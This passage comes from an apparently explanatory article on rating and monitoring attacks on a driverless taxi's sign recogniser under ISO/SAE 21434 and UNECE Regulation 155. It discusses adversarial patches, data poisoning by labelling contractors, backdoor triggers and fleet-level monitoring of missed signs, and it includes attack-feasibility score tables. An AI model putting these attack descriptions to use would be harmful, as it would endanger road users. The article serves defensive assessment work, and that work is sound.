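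Robustness testing for safety can miss an attack, though. A recogniser might correctly read a thousand dirty, faded or snow-covered signs and still fail on a pattern designed to deceive it, because an attacker can search for the model's weak points. A manufacturer should use the results to lower a feasibility rating only if the tests included such patterns.

ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a companion project to ISO/SAE 21434, covers assurance levels and target attack feasibility. An assurance level sets how rigorously a company should check its protection. A target attack feasibility sets how difficult an attack should be once the protection is in place. The taxi's manufacturer could set a target of "low" for the patch attack, meaning that the attack should score at least 20 points. It would then have to show that no easier patch works. ISO/SAE 21434 is under review, and a new edition could usefully explain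 which attack vector to choose when the attacker changes only the vehicle's surroundings.

### Rating accidents and attacks together

Even with these documents, accidents and attacks still need to be analysed together, since both can result from the same weakness in a model. In April 2026, Pavlitska and colleagues proposed a workflow that joins TARA to HARA, the hazard analysis in ISO 26262. Analysts using HARA rate the severity of a malfunction, how often the vehicle is exposed to the situation, and whether anyone can control the outcome.

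The assessor defines the system once, then lists hazards and threats side by side for five limitations of neural networks:

- **Generalisation:** the model fails on scenes unlike its training data.
- **Efficiency:** it needs so much computing power that results may arrive late.
- **Explainability:** engineers cannot easily trace why it made a decision.
- **Plausibility:** it confidently reports impossible things, such as a floating pedestrian.
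- **Robustness:** small or deliberate changes to the input cause errors.

The armchair in the taxi's lane would appear in both lists under generalisation, so one team could plan more varied training data to address both entries and avoid paying for it twice.

The two entries still need separate ratings because HARA's exposure rating reflects only how often the situation arises by chance. The workflow assumes a vehicle at Level 3 or above and rates implausible outputs as more controllable because a driver may regain control. A driverless taxi has no driver, so its manufacturer should change that rating.

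Pavlitska and colleagues list six assets but analyse only three: sensor data, the network's behaviour and its outputs. They leave out the model update and training pipeline because the five limitations do not directly affect it. An attacker must get into that pipeline to poison the training data, so an assessor who has not analysed it has little basis for judging how easy the attack is.

Their table nevertheless rates poisoning as highly feasible because of "easy injection", and a sticker on a vehicle as of medium feasibility because it "needs physical proximity". The attack-potential points in ISO/SAE 21434 can be used to test these reasons. The entries below are assumptions, and equipment scores 0 in every row.

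| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who breaks into the training data | One month: 4 | Expert: 6 | Confidential: 7 | Difficult: 10 | 27 | Very low |
| Contractor who labels the images | One week: 1 | Proficient: 3 | Restricted: 3 | Easy: 1 | 8 | High |
| Driver who puts a sticker on their own car | One week: 1 | Proficient: 3 | Public: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | 4 | High |

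"Easy injection" describes what a contractor could do, but not an outsider. If the manufacturer uses contractors, the high rating can stand, but the reason given should name them, because the best defence is then to check their labels. Stronger protection against intruders would not stop a contractor from injecting data.

"Physical proximity" is a weak reason for the medium rating. The sticker makes the model detect an empty road where a vehicle is standing, and an attacker can attach it to their own vehicle, so getting close takes no effort. Medium may still be correct if the pattern is hard to design, but that would need to be tested on the model.

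Pavlitska and colleagues also rate an attack with an implausible object as having low feasibility because it is "detectable if monitored". This assumes a monitor that works and reacts in time. The rating should not depend on such a monitor until the manufacturer has tested one.

### When retraining makes an assessment out of date

An assessment based on tests of one machine-learning model may be wrong for the next version. Regulation 155 does not specify how much of the assessment a manufacturer must repeat. UNECE defines a vehicle type by the manufacturer's designation and the essential aspects of the vehicle's electronics and external interfaces that are relevant to cybersecurity. New weights normally don't change any of these, so a taxi with a retrained recogniser remains the same type.

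The manufacturer must, however, notify the authority of any modification that affects the type's cybersecurity performance or the required documentation. The authority can then accept the change or ask for further assessment and tests. If retraining raised the patch's success rate from 30% to 60%, it would be hard to argue that cybersecurity performance had not changed. But the manufacturer can only detect such a change by testing the new version, so it has to test before it knows whether it must notify the authority.

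Annual reports are too infrequent to fill this gap. The Regulation requires manufacturers to report at least once a year on attacks and on whether their defences still work, but a company that retrains its recogniser every month would release twelve versions between two reports. Manufacturers must also keep their risk assessments current, and that duty is more useful here.

Keeping it current need not mean starting again each time. Only some parts of the assessment depend on the model's weights.

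| Part of the assessment | After routine retraining |
|---|---|
| Damage scenario and impact | Keep, unless the recogniser has a new function |
| Attack through the map server | Keep, unless the new version changes how the planner uses the map |
| Time and skill needed to design a patch | Check again by designing patches for the new version |
| Results with known patches | Repeat the tests |
| Claim that patches made on other models do not work | Treat as unproven until tests confirm it |
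| Poisoning | Check where the new data came from and who labelled it |

A new sensor, a different model architecture or a planner that gives the recogniser more influence calls for a full reassessment. A change of data supplier does too, because it brings in new people who could poison the data.

Running old patches on the new model takes little effort, but retraining may have taught the recogniser to resist exactly those patterns while leaving it open to slightly different ones. The company should therefore also give its testers a fixed amount of time to design new patches for each version. If they needed a month to design a working patch for the last version and a day for this one, the feasibility score has changed even though every old patch now fails.

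The number of tests also matters. Suppose the taxi stops on all 100 approaches to a patched sign. If the approaches are independent, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a taxi that fails on 3% of approaches has a 5% chance of passing all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 approaches without a failure. Few companies could do that on a track for every patch and monthly version. A reasonable compromise is to test each version in the laboratory and return to the track when results worsen or the design changes.

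None of these tests would reliably find a backdoor, since the testers do not know the trigger. Records of who added and labelled each image are more useful against this threat than more driving tests.

An assessment can also become outdated while the model stays the same, for instance if someone publishes a working adversarial patch. The Regulation covers this too, because it requires manufacturers to check whether their defences still work against new threats. The company should record the model version and the date beside each rating. In May 2026, GlobalAutoRegs listed a proposal to add provisions on software identification to 13 UN vehicle regulations, including Regulation 155, which could help authorities match an approval to the software running in a vehicle.

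### What missed signs can reveal

Regulation 155 requires continual monitoring of vehicles in use, including the ability to detect attacks by analysing vehicle data and logs. Ordinary security software looks for unusual messages or programs, and an adversarial patch produces neither. The taxi company can instead compare the recogniser's output with a map and check where it misses signs.

| Pattern of missed signs | Likely causes |
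|---|---|
| Many taxis, one junction | A patch, or a branch in front of the sign |
| One taxi, many junctions | Tape or dirt on its camera |
| Many taxis, many junctions, soon after an update | A worse model or a tampered update |
| Many taxis, several junctions, similar marks on the signs | A backdoor trigger, or copies of one patch |

A few misses can be enough to reveal a patch. Suppose the recogniser normally misses a sign on one pass in a thousand, and a patch raises this to 30%. If the company inspects any sign that its taxis miss at least twice in ten passes, it has an 85% chance of catching the patch in those ten passes. For an ordinary sign, the chance of a false alarm is about 1 in 22,000. False alarms will be more common in practice because a branch or low sun can make several taxis in a row miss a sign, though an inspector would also want to know about a branch blocking a sign.

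The inspector needs the camera images, the recogniser's output and the model version to find the cause. UNECE requires data for this kind of investigation but does not list these items. It also requires monitoring to respect the privacy of owners and drivers, and street images also show passers-by. Saving a few seconds around each missed sign would be easier to justify than recording every journey in full.

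The comparison works only for signs on the map. It would miss a patch on a temporary stop sign at roadworks. If a patch stayed up long enough for an automatically updated map to drop the sign, the alarms would also stop. The company should therefore have an inspector check a stop sign before its taxis' observations can delete it from the map.
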